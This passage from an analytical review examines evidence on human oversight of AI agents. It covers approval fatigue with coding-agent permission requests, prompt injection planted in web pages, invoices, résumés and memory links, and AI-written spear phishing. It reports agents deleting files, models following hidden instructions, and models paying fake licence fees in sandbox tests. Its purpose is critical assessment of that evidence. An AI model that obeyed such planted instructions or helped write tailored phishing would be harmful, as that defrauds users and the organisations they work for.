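People also fail to use correct AI advice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected about a third of the correct answers given without an explanation or sources, and a fifth of those given with both. Shaw and Nave's participants solved only 71.0% of the puzzles for which the chatbot would have given them the correct answer, mainly because they often didn't ask it.

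Some of this reluctance is unrelated to the quality of the advice. Li and Aral showed people the same text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. People trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it. Only the result for sharing held up in all of the paper's statistical checks.

A trial with physicians in late 2023 is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some physicians a language model in addition to their usual references. The model did not make them more accurate, according to HCPLive's *Using Language Models as Diagnosis Aid Doesn't Improve Physician Accuracy*. The physicians may have ignored good advice, or the advice may have been no better than their own judgement.

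Distrusting everything an AI system recommends would prevent overreliance, but at a high price. Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate. If the chatbot is right with probability *q*, people who have access to it solve this share of the puzzles:

31.5% + 39.5% × *q*

People without the chatbot solve 45.8% of the puzzles, so access helps on average whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people with access would solve about 69%, and a ban would lower that by 23 percentage points. This assumes that people would use a reliable chatbot in the same way as one that was wrong half the time. They might well use it more, in which case a ban would lower their results further.

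People who override AI advice on instinct don't necessarily do better than if they had followed it. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

Every puzzle counts the same, but one fraudulent transfer can cost more than an assistant saves in a year. That is a good reason to check risky payments, as in the earlier cost calculation, but not to reject the assistant's help with everything else. The bookkeeper needs a way to tell good advice from bad, because a general warning to be suspicious may reduce acceptance of both.

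### From planted errors to attacks

No attacker took part in these experiments, but the researchers chose the errors deliberately, and in that respect the errors resemble an attacker's more than a model's ordinary mistakes. Shaw and Nave used the wrong answer that people find most tempting. Liu and colleagues left some items in their false ranking where people expected them, so that participants would not notice the problem too quickly. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 write several explanations for each statement and selected from the best, and they point out that a malicious actor could do the same.

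A person who sees only the recommendation cannot react to where the error came from. The finding that people often follow plausible wrong advice and feel confident about it should therefore apply to attacks as well, though the exact rates will probably differ.

One reason is that errors were far more common in these experiments, as in HAT-Lab, than in office work. About half of the advice was wrong in the studies by Shaw and Nave and by Danry and colleagues, and half of the recommendations in Qazi's flawed set were wrong.

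Participants could also often find the truth by working through a puzzle, rereading the article about sneezing or searching for a ticket price in Copenhagen. But if the bookkeeper's assistant links to the forged invoice, checking the link only confirms the false account number, so the benefit that Kim and colleagues found for sources would probably disappear. Honest statements of uncertainty might not help much either, since the assistant could correctly report high confidence that the number matches the invoice.

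Other differences favour the defender. For example, firms can require a second approval. The experiments also count any wrong answer as a failure, while a fraudster needs someone to approve a particular payment to a particular account.

Even without these differences, the experiments would not provide a single acceptance rate for the chain of probabilities. People gave the chatbot's wrong answer in about 80% of the puzzles for which they consulted it, while the physicians seem to have reached the right diagnosis in most cases where the advice was wrong. To find out how often its own staff would approve a forged payment, a firm would have to test them on payments.

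## How people handle approval requests in daily use

At work, people answer approval requests while trying to get something else done, and they face the consequences of their answers. Most records of how people handle these requests come from programmers, who let agents edit files and run commands on their own computers. A coding agent may take hundreds of these steps in one session and can ask permission for many of them.

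### User review in 290 reports

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, was the source of 205. In 158 reports, somebody had suffered confirmed harm, such as deleted documents. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and the remaining 83 described a weakness without showing damage.

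Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, so the agent never asked for approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it. These counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

The larger group had chosen in advance not to receive approval requests, usually because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds.

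As with other collections of incidents, the counts can't show how often the check fails, because a programmer who refuses a request to delete the wrong folder has no incident to report.

### Approving the wording and not the consequence

Zhong and colleagues give the command "python3 setup.py" as one example of an uninformative request. It runs the program in a file called setup.py. Many projects contain a file with that name, and the command looks routine.

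When an agent asks to run a program file, the request doesn't show what the file contains. The program might create one empty folder, or it might install twenty other programs and change the user's settings, and the request would be worded the same way in both cases. To know what they were approving, the user would have to open the file and read it, along with any other files it uses.

Longer requests can be just as hard to judge. In another example, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a dense script of several commands, and one option was to approve it and never be asked about that editing command again. Choosing that option would apparently have approved later edits to other files too.

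### How practitioners say they decide

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then used the interviews to write a survey. Of the 115 people who completed it, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. They could give more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 107 people |
|---|---|
| I read requests carefully | 47.7% |
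| I skim them | 33.6% |
| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| I check more carefully when the request is unexpected | 63.6% |

These are self-reports and may be flattering. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third have become less careful. Most HAT-Lab participants also said they often checked AI output, yet most missed every attack.

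In interviews, practitioners gave some of their reasons for not reading every permission request. One said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". The same person had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another, describing a job due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything".

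Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. They advise developers not to treat past approvals as a lasting preference. The interviews support this possibility, but they can't show how many approvals have each cause. Trust plays some part, since 31.8% of the survey respondents said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable.

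Someone who clicks through requests may also check the agent's work in other ways. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result after the agent finishes, which may be soon enough if nobody has used the code yet.

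### Approval and interruption in usage records

Anthropic can directly measure how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, respond to permission requests. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The increase is hard to interpret because the models and the users have probably both changed in between.

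Both figures leave out actions that never produced a request. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

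Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which suggests "some form of active monitoring". This is reasonable, but the figures don't establish that experienced users check as much as before. Once people switch off approval requests, they can no longer object by refusing one and have to interrupt the agent instead, so some increase in interruptions would follow even if they objected no more often than before.

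Users also interrupt agents for mixed reasons. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither category measures how often a user stopped something harmful.

The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that some of the shift may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

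Independent records show a similar pattern of interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, for instance by correcting the agent or reporting that something didn't work. These early adopters objected often, but mostly after they had seen a result.

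### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

An approval rate of 97% could mean that people have stopped checking, or that nearly all the requests are harmless and people are right to approve them. Anthropic favours the first explanation in its August post, although it concedes that most requests are probably routine. In the same post, it announces that an automated check will replace most of these requests, so it had a reason to stress how poorly people handle them.

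The approval rate alone can't settle the matter. Suppose that a share *h* of requests should be refused, and that people approve a share *a* of the harmless requests and a share *b* of the harmful ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *b*

If only 1% of requests are harmful, *b* could be anything from zero to 100% and the approval rate would move by just one percentage point. In this invented example, two groups each answer 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

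| Group | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 210 of 9,900 | 90 of 100 | 97% |
| Inattentive | 286 of 9,900 | 14 of 100 | 97% |

People refuse harmless requests for ordinary reasons, such as wanting the agent to do something else first. The usage records look identical for the two groups, but one group approves 10 harmful actions and the other approves 86.

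There is some evidence that *h* is small. When Anthropic had its model classify about a million actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure covers a wide range of software, not just Claude Code, and reversible actions can also do damage. Even so, it would be surprising if a large share of permission requests deserved a refusal.

Anthropic also measured *b* directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% refused when it came after 50 or more requests.

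That is the best evidence of approval fatigue so far, and Willison agrees that "Confirmation fatigue is real". But the testers, like most participants in experiments, had little to lose. Part of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who got through 50 requests were the fastest clickers from the start. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found similar trouble among people without a software background during a simulated day of office tasks. Participants who had set standing rules personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

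Anthropic also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. This may be because people pay attention when they have something worth reading. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another way to do the job, so they could reject many more plans than commands even if they read both with equal care.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a decline in attention over months of real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects, covering 11,429 reviews in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. These rates are much lower than Anthropic's because reviewers were judging finished pieces of work, and many reviews consisted only of comments. Approval of human-written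 code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

Comments on specific lines of code also fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, since a reviewer who had learned to trust the agent would still inspect the code as closely as before. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix, so if the agents' code had improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality over time, which they would need to distinguish habituation from justified trust.

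For permission requests, the equivalent would be a random sample of real requests that experts grade as harmless or harmful without knowing how the user answered. If users refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, they are checking. Similar refusal rates would mean either that users aren't checking or that the requests don't give them enough information to tell the two apart. Records of how long people spent on each request, and whether they opened the file it named, would help distinguish these explanations.

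Harmful requests may be so rare that even a large sample contains few of them. A company could solve this by inserting fake dangerous requests at random times in its employees' real work, much as many companies already send staff fake phishing emails. The random timing would also show whether employees pay less attention as they handle more requests.

In the sessions Baumann and colleagues collected in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, the code users kept introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code people wrote themselves. So users accepted some code that should have been fixed first. This doesn't show whether they didn't check the code or checked it and didn't recognise the flaws.

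### From coding accidents to fraudulent payments

Most of the harm in these records did not involve an attacker. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, while the model chose a wrong action in 130. Anthropic's examples from its own offices are similar. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted shared copies of code.

These accidents often look odd to someone who reads the request. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. That habit wouldn't catch the forged invoice, because the bookkeeper had asked for that payment.

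The bookkeeper is better off than a programmer in some ways. She may approve five payments a day instead of hundreds of commands, so fatigue should be less of a problem, and her screen shows an amount and an account number where a programmer might see only a file name. But programmers can test code before they use it, and they can often restore an earlier version of a file. Even so, the damage was permanent in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether it was. Once the bookkeeper approves a payment, she depends on the bank to get the money back.

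## Manipulated content found on the web and in reported cases

Ordinary companies have started planting content for other people's AI assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported on links, found in 60 days of email traffic, that open an assistant with a request already typed in. It identified 50 distinct requests, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that told the assistant to remember the company, typically as a trusted source. The links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Someone who clicks one gets the summary, but the assistant may also save the company's claim about itself.

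If an assistant saves a claim from one of these links, it later treats the claim as the user's preference. Suppose the bookkeeper clicks such a button on a packaging company's blog in March. When she asks for a shortlist of suppliers in June, the assistant may put that company first or rely on its blog to compare prices. The answer looks normal to her, and she has probably forgotten the click. Microsoft adds that many of these websites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the site may also trust what strangers write there.

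All the senders were legitimate businesses, and one was a security company. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, which their makers advertise as a way to get AI systems to cite a website more often.

Microsoft observed attempts to plant claims in AI assistants' memories through links. Whether an assistant saved the claim depended on the product and changed over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own assistant, Copilot. It gives customers a search that finds employees who clicked such links, but its report contains no count of clicks, altered memories or changed advice. The report opens with a story about a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned memory. Microsoft calls this story hypothetical, then writes "This isn't a thought experiment", which is true of the attempts to plant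 claims but not of the finance chief's decision.

### Instructions on web pages

Microsoft did not say how many links it had examined, so its count can't show how common the practice is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides a better basis for estimating that. The study, which appeared in April and was revised in November, used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly a website).

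A program searched the pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many of the matches were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which the researchers separated from instructions meant for AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

The team also used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find more examples, which brought the total to 15,387. It sorted them into six purposes:

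| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputations | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it may be self-defence. A website owner who wants to stop AI companies from collecting pages might well try to fill the companies' data with nonsense. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections, and at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must have had both disruptive and protective ones, because the host counts for the two groups add up to more than the total.

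Reputation manipulation is the category closest to bad advice. It includes promoting a product, demanding positive reviews and getting AI systems to cite a particular source. The number of injections can overstate how many people are doing this, because one operator can put the same text on hundreds of pages. More than a third of the 1,521 cases were attempts to force citations, all from two hosts.

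The team tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received every page in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. Models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Format of the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the page in a browser | 1.1% | 3.5% |
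| HTML, the page's underlying code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, following 8.0% of the injections. The other groups of models followed between 2.4% and 3.4% in that format. Converting a page to plain text removes signs that some of it was invisible to human readers, so a hidden instruction looks like any other sentence.

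Some of the rates are low because pages were too long for the model, not because it resisted the injections. But leaving out the failed runs would raise the rate only to about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses. A more serious limitation is that the study mixes different kinds of injections and gives no separate success rate for promotional text. A model that refuses to produce random numbers might still repeat a flattering claim about a product. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it.

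These figures combine content planted on real websites with laboratory tests of whether AI systems adopted it. No real user's agent took part, and no person decided whether to act on a summary.

The search also could not cover most social media, pages behind a login, or text that a website shows only to AI agents. More importantly for the bookkeeper, it looked for phrases typical of instructions, which a false fact does not contain, so it would have missed a web page with a forged account number.

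Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. The malicious injections were generally crude, and few tried to steal data. Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it did not publish the number of cases. If the starting number was small, a few new websites could account for the increase.

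### Pages and emails aimed at payments

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler described two groups of more openly criminal websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation. Its hidden text told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error and directed them to a payment page. Another site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the genuine site.

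Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent that could make simulated payments with no spending limit. Four of them, two Llama models from Meta and two Gemini models from Google, paid for the licence. The agent decided when to use its tools, so the test measures how often it paid on its own, not how often a person would have approved the payment.

Whether models accepted the fake DeBank site depended on what else they could read. No model accepted it when the genuine site was also available for comparison. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when there were no other sources. Having last year's payments to compare with a new invoice would probably help the bookkeeper's assistant in the same way.

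Zscaler concluded that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the agents adopted their content in a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no real money. Zscaler reported no approvals or losses by real users of agents.

The cryptocurrency account named on the licence page had received payments, but SC Media reported that none were for the small amount requested there. That is some evidence against successful attacks, but the page also accepted cards, and card payments would not appear in the cryptocurrency account. Human visitors saw the same offer, so a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

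Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have chosen small amounts to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A forger uses the same trick by keeping an invoice below the $1,000 threshold at which the firm checks invoices.

A case from October 2026 is much closer to the bookkeeper's. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the email security company Sublime Security found fake invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers. The senders posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, added invented earlier messages, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails also contained invisible instructions for any AI agent that summarised or handled the recipient's mail.

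This evidence again concerns the planting of content. Even if a controller had paid, it would be hard to establish what part the agent had played, because the visible email could have worked as a fraud without one, as fake invoices did long before AI assistants existed. An investigator would have to find out whether the controller had read the email, an agent's summary of it, or both.

Attackers can also target the AI system that approves content. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" discovered in December 2025. Hidden text on the page was meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, which would then have reached human shoppers. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against an ad-checking system in use.

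### Hidden text in job applications and academic papers

Job applicants have a motive to plant content in the documents employers ask them to send. A recruiter may see an ordinary résumé while the hiring software also extracts text hidden in white letters or a tiny font.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés supplied by hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and found deliberately hidden content in about 1% of them. One of their two detection methods compared an image of each page with the text that software could extract from it.

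More than 90% of the hidden content consisted only of data, such as lists of skills or invented work experience, so fewer than about one résumé in 1,000 contained a hidden instruction. If Zhang and colleagues had searched only for explicit instructions, as Khodayari and colleagues did on the web, they would have missed at least 90% of the manipulation they found.

Some of these applicants may not have been trying to influence a language model. Hidden keywords can also fool simpler software that counts matching words, and more than half of the résumés came from a collection covering six and a half years. The share of résumés with hidden content rose sharply at times in 2024 and fell slightly in the most recent year, but the number kept growing because there were more applications.

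Applicants have planted content in documents that reached real hiring systems, but the evidence does not show how many received a better score or an interview because of it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) measured changes in the screening outcome, but used artificial résumés. When filters were the only defence, 16.7% of the attacks still changed the outcome. An employer could run a similar test on real applications by screening each one with and without the hidden text, then checking whether a recruiter would have made a different decision.

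The evidence on academic papers is weaker. In 2025, news reports described researchers who had hidden text in their papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems. Unit 42 lists these cases among the low-impact or anecdotal examples of prompt injection, and Zhang and colleagues also call such reports largely anecdotal.

These papers again show that people plant hidden text for AI systems to read. A favourable review would not prove that the text worked, since the paper might be good or the reviewer might not have used AI. To find out, an editor would need to know which reviewers used an AI system, what it recommended, and whether it would have recommended the same thing without the hidden text.

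### Why there are so few confirmed victims

Addison (2026), a product director at the security company Darktrace, says prompt injection has only a handful of documented victims in the French-language post *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*. The post names no victims, and its two main examples are attack techniques.

One explanation is that successful attacks are rare. The injections Google found were mostly unsophisticated, and 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test did not pay. The injections Khodayari and colleagues tested also rarely worked, and unlike contestants in the Gray Swan contest, the people who wrote them could not revise them against each model. Criminals can also skip the AI and send the bookkeeper a forged invoice directly.

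The other explanation is that people rarely recognise these attacks. To confirm that the bookkeeper was a victim, an investigator would need the planted content, a record that her assistant had read it, evidence that it had changed the assistant's recommendation, and proof that she had acted on that recommendation. The bank would have only the last of these.

Planted content may also disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues opened the affected pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in ordinary page elements were gone. Others last much longer. Among pages that had injections in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had one in the earlier copy. This figure probably overstates how long injections last, because it leaves out those removed before October 2025.

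Some victims would have little reason to investigate. A developer whose agent spent $3 on a useless licence might never look at the charge. Someone whose assistant recommended the second-best supplier may not know anything went wrong.

A simple calculation shows how much the lack of confirmed cases can tell us. Suppose there are *N* victims, and each has an independent probability *r* of being recognised as one. The chance that nobody confirms a single case is

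(1 − *r*)^*N*

If each victim has a 50% chance of being recognised, the probability that ten victims all remain undetected is about 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1%, there is a 37% probability that even 100 victims would produce no confirmed case. These recognition rates are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. People notice when an agent deletes their files or empties an account, and they often look for the cause, but they are much less likely to notice biased advice.

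The shortage of known victims is therefore fairly good evidence that web pages are not yet causing agents to do dramatic damage on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence about poisoned recommendations. Forged invoices fall in between. The firm will discover the fraud when the real supplier eventually complains about not being paid, but it may never ask whether the bookkeeper's AI assistant helped to cause it.

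Incident databases can also list losses that nobody has documented. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in one such database, states that the two campaigns found by Zscaler caused financial losses. However, the only AI agent payments Zscaler had reported were simulated in its sandbox.

### The interests of security companies

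Many of these findings come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Microsoft's report on poisoned memories includes search queries for customers of its security products, and hireEZ has added the résumé detectors to its software. Darktrace's post ends with questions for readers to ask their email security provider, followed by a link to Darktrace's email product.

These companies also see email and web traffic that independent researchers rarely can, so their reports are worth considering. Other researchers can check whether a website contains hidden text, so a company's interests are more likely to affect which cases it publishes and how alarming it makes them sound. Unit 42, for example, writes that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection, but it rates the severity of attacks by the attackers' intent because it has limited information about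 which techniques succeed.

Counts based on automatic warning signs need particular care. Addison reports that the number of Darktrace customer deployments with signs of possible prompt injection has risen 90% since the company began monitoring in late 2025. The post gives no starting number, and Addison acknowledges that Darktrace cannot always tell whether a case was an attack on an AI system.

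Such signs can mislead. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported a large phishing campaign that used invisible characters best known from research on prompt injection. The senders used them to break up words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words. A detector that treated these characters as proof of prompt injection would have counted many ordinary phishing emails as attacks on AI agents.

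Khodayari and colleagues, who work independently or at research institutions, make more restrained claims than most vendors. They conclude that injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but is common enough to deserve attention.

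## How generative AI scales phishing, false news and bad advice

Generative AI can help someone deceive people in two ways. It can write the deceptive material, such as a phishing email or a false news story. An AI assistant can also find deceptive material that somebody has published and pass it on in its answer. For example, the bookkeeper might receive a fluent AI-written email from a supplier that doesn't exist, or she might ask her assistant where to buy boxes and have it recommend that supplier's website.

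The forged invoice was also relayed deception, but the attacker had to get it into one firm's folder. A page on the open web can reach any assistant whose user asks a related question.

| | AI-written deception | Relayed deception |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Each extra message costs almost nothing to write | One page can serve any number of questions |
| Personalisation | The attacker has to find out about the target | The assistant fits the claim to the user's question |
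| Language | Fluent in many languages | The assistant restates the claim in its own words |
| Remaining obstacle | Getting the message past filters to a person | Getting an assistant to retrieve the page and believe it |

### Tailored phishing without the labour

Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular person. It takes time because the attacker has to look up the target's job, colleagues and interests. Researchers automated part of this work before ChatGPT. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a tool from 2018 that wrote messages based on people's social media posts and achieved click rates of 30% to 66%. In 2023, according to *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a researcher used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write spear-phishing messages for more than 600 British members of parliament. This showed that a model could write such messages in bulk, but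 it did not show whether they would deceive anyone.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding and colleagues (2024) compared phishing emails written by AI and by human experts, using 101 volunteers divided into four groups. When an AI system researched and wrote the emails by itself, 54% of recipients clicked, the same share as for the human experts' emails. With some human help, the AI system reached 56%. Ordinary, untailored phishing emails got 12%.

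The AI system therefore matched the experts. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on each 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest advantage for either side. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be due to chance, but it mostly shows the value of tailoring the emails, which the experts also did. *Network Intrusion Detection* reports that AI-written emails were also as effective as those by communications professionals in a larger workplace study of lateral phishing, in which the message seems to come from inside the recipient's organisation.

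A tie can still make fraud much more profitable. Suppose a message costs *c* to prepare, has a probability *p* of producing a theft, and the average theft brings in *v*. The fraudster's expected profit per message is

*p* × *v* − *c*

Suppose a well-tailored phishing email has a 0.4% chance (*p*) of succeeding. If a person spends half an hour researching and writing it, at a cost of $10, the fraudster can expect a profit only if a successful email would bring in more than $2,500. If an AI system does the same work for five cents, that threshold falls to $12.50. A small packaging customer that wasn't worth half an hour's work then becomes a worthwhile target, even though the emails are no more convincing.

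This kind of reasoning underlies the claim in Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. The figure is Heiding and colleagues' estimate of potential profit, not a record of what criminals have earned.

### How one experiment became an industry figure

The same page of Microsoft's report gives click rates of 54% for AI-automated emails and 12% for "standard attempts". It leaves out the human experts, so readers could easily think AI had made phishing 4.5 times as persuasive. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on AI-written phishing, lists the same two percentages under industry reports and attributes them to "AI-enabled phishing operations". In April 2026, Microsoft warned of "a 450% increase in click-through rates". If this refers to the same two numbers, it is also a miscalculation, because a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase.

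All three documents appear to rest on about 50 volunteers in two groups of one experiment. Someone who came across all three might mistake them for three separate pieces of evidence about real crime.

### Newer trials

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written emails on 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link. Heiding and Lermen call these 12 people "compromised", but the link led only to a page that explained the study.

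About 4.5% of the team's 268 emails worked, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing in the 2024 experiment. The two studies involved different people, and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, so we can't conclude that AI-written phishing has become less effective. But AI-written email clearly has no fixed click rate. Heiding and Lermen also didn't send any human-written emails for comparison.

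Emails written by Meta's models got eight clicks from 91 attempts, while those written by DeepSeek and GPT got none from 73. The emails used different templates, so the difference in clicks may be due more to what the emails offered than to which model wrote them.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate emails that a model wrote from public social media data. Participants found these emails less suspicious than samples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects phishing reports. The comparison favours the AI emails because the samples were not written for these participants.

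Among the 35 AI-written emails, the more personal an email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (a rank correlation of −0.49, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were poorly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey, where AI-written messages became more convincing as the researchers added workplace details. However, participants knew the context, and the paper warns that it measured what they said they would do ("click intention"), not whether they clicked. It also warns that cheaper messages are not necessarily as convincing.

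None of these newer studies compared human-written and AI-written emails that had the same amount of personal detail and went to similar groups of people. The older trials are still better evidence on whether AI writes more persuasive phishing than people do, and they suggest that skilled people and AI do about equally well.

The subject of a phishing email can matter more than whether a person or a language model wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing, describes a 2017 experiment on 7,225 students. The average click rate was 13.3%, but an email that threatened the students' course registration reached 37.3% without the help of a language model.

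### Why a click is not a loss

Before anyone loses money, the person who clicked has to enter a password or approve a payment, the attacker has to get past any further security checks, and the bank has to release the money. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently nearly lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* analysed 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent between 2016 and 2020. People clicked in 12.47% of cases, but submitted login details in only 2.99% of the cases where the simulation requested them. Even with a stolen password, an attacker may not be able to get into the account. Microsoft's 2025 report estimates that modern multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, reduces the risk of account compromise by more than 99%.

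Click rates from experiments also can't simply be applied to the phishing that companies detect. Microsoft counted 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A 54% click rate would have meant about 4.5 billion clicks, or more than one for every two people on Earth. Filters stop many phishing emails, and most aren't carefully researched like the ones in the experiment.

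Microsoft also detected about 10.7 million business email compromise attacks that quarter, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague, manager or supplier to get a payment. The bookkeeper has to worry about this kind of fraud. Microsoft attributes most of the volume to "low-effort, generic outreach messages", which is surprising if tailoring is now almost free. Perhaps criminals send a generic message first to find out who replies, and tailor the messages that follow.

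Writing is also only one part of a phishing operation. Tycoon2FA was a subscription service that helped criminals get around multifactor authentication. After Microsoft and its partners disrupted it in March 2026, phishing linked to the service fell 92% from its earlier average, according to Microsoft's report on the second quarter. Its customers could presumably still use AI to write emails, but they had lost much of the infrastructure for sending them and collecting the results. The 92% figure covers only this service, so some customers may have moved to another.

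### What the FBI's figures can tell us

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI separately for the first time in its report on 2025. PPC Land gives these totals:

| Complaints in 2025 | Number | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion |
| Complaints that referenced AI | 22,364 | $893 million |

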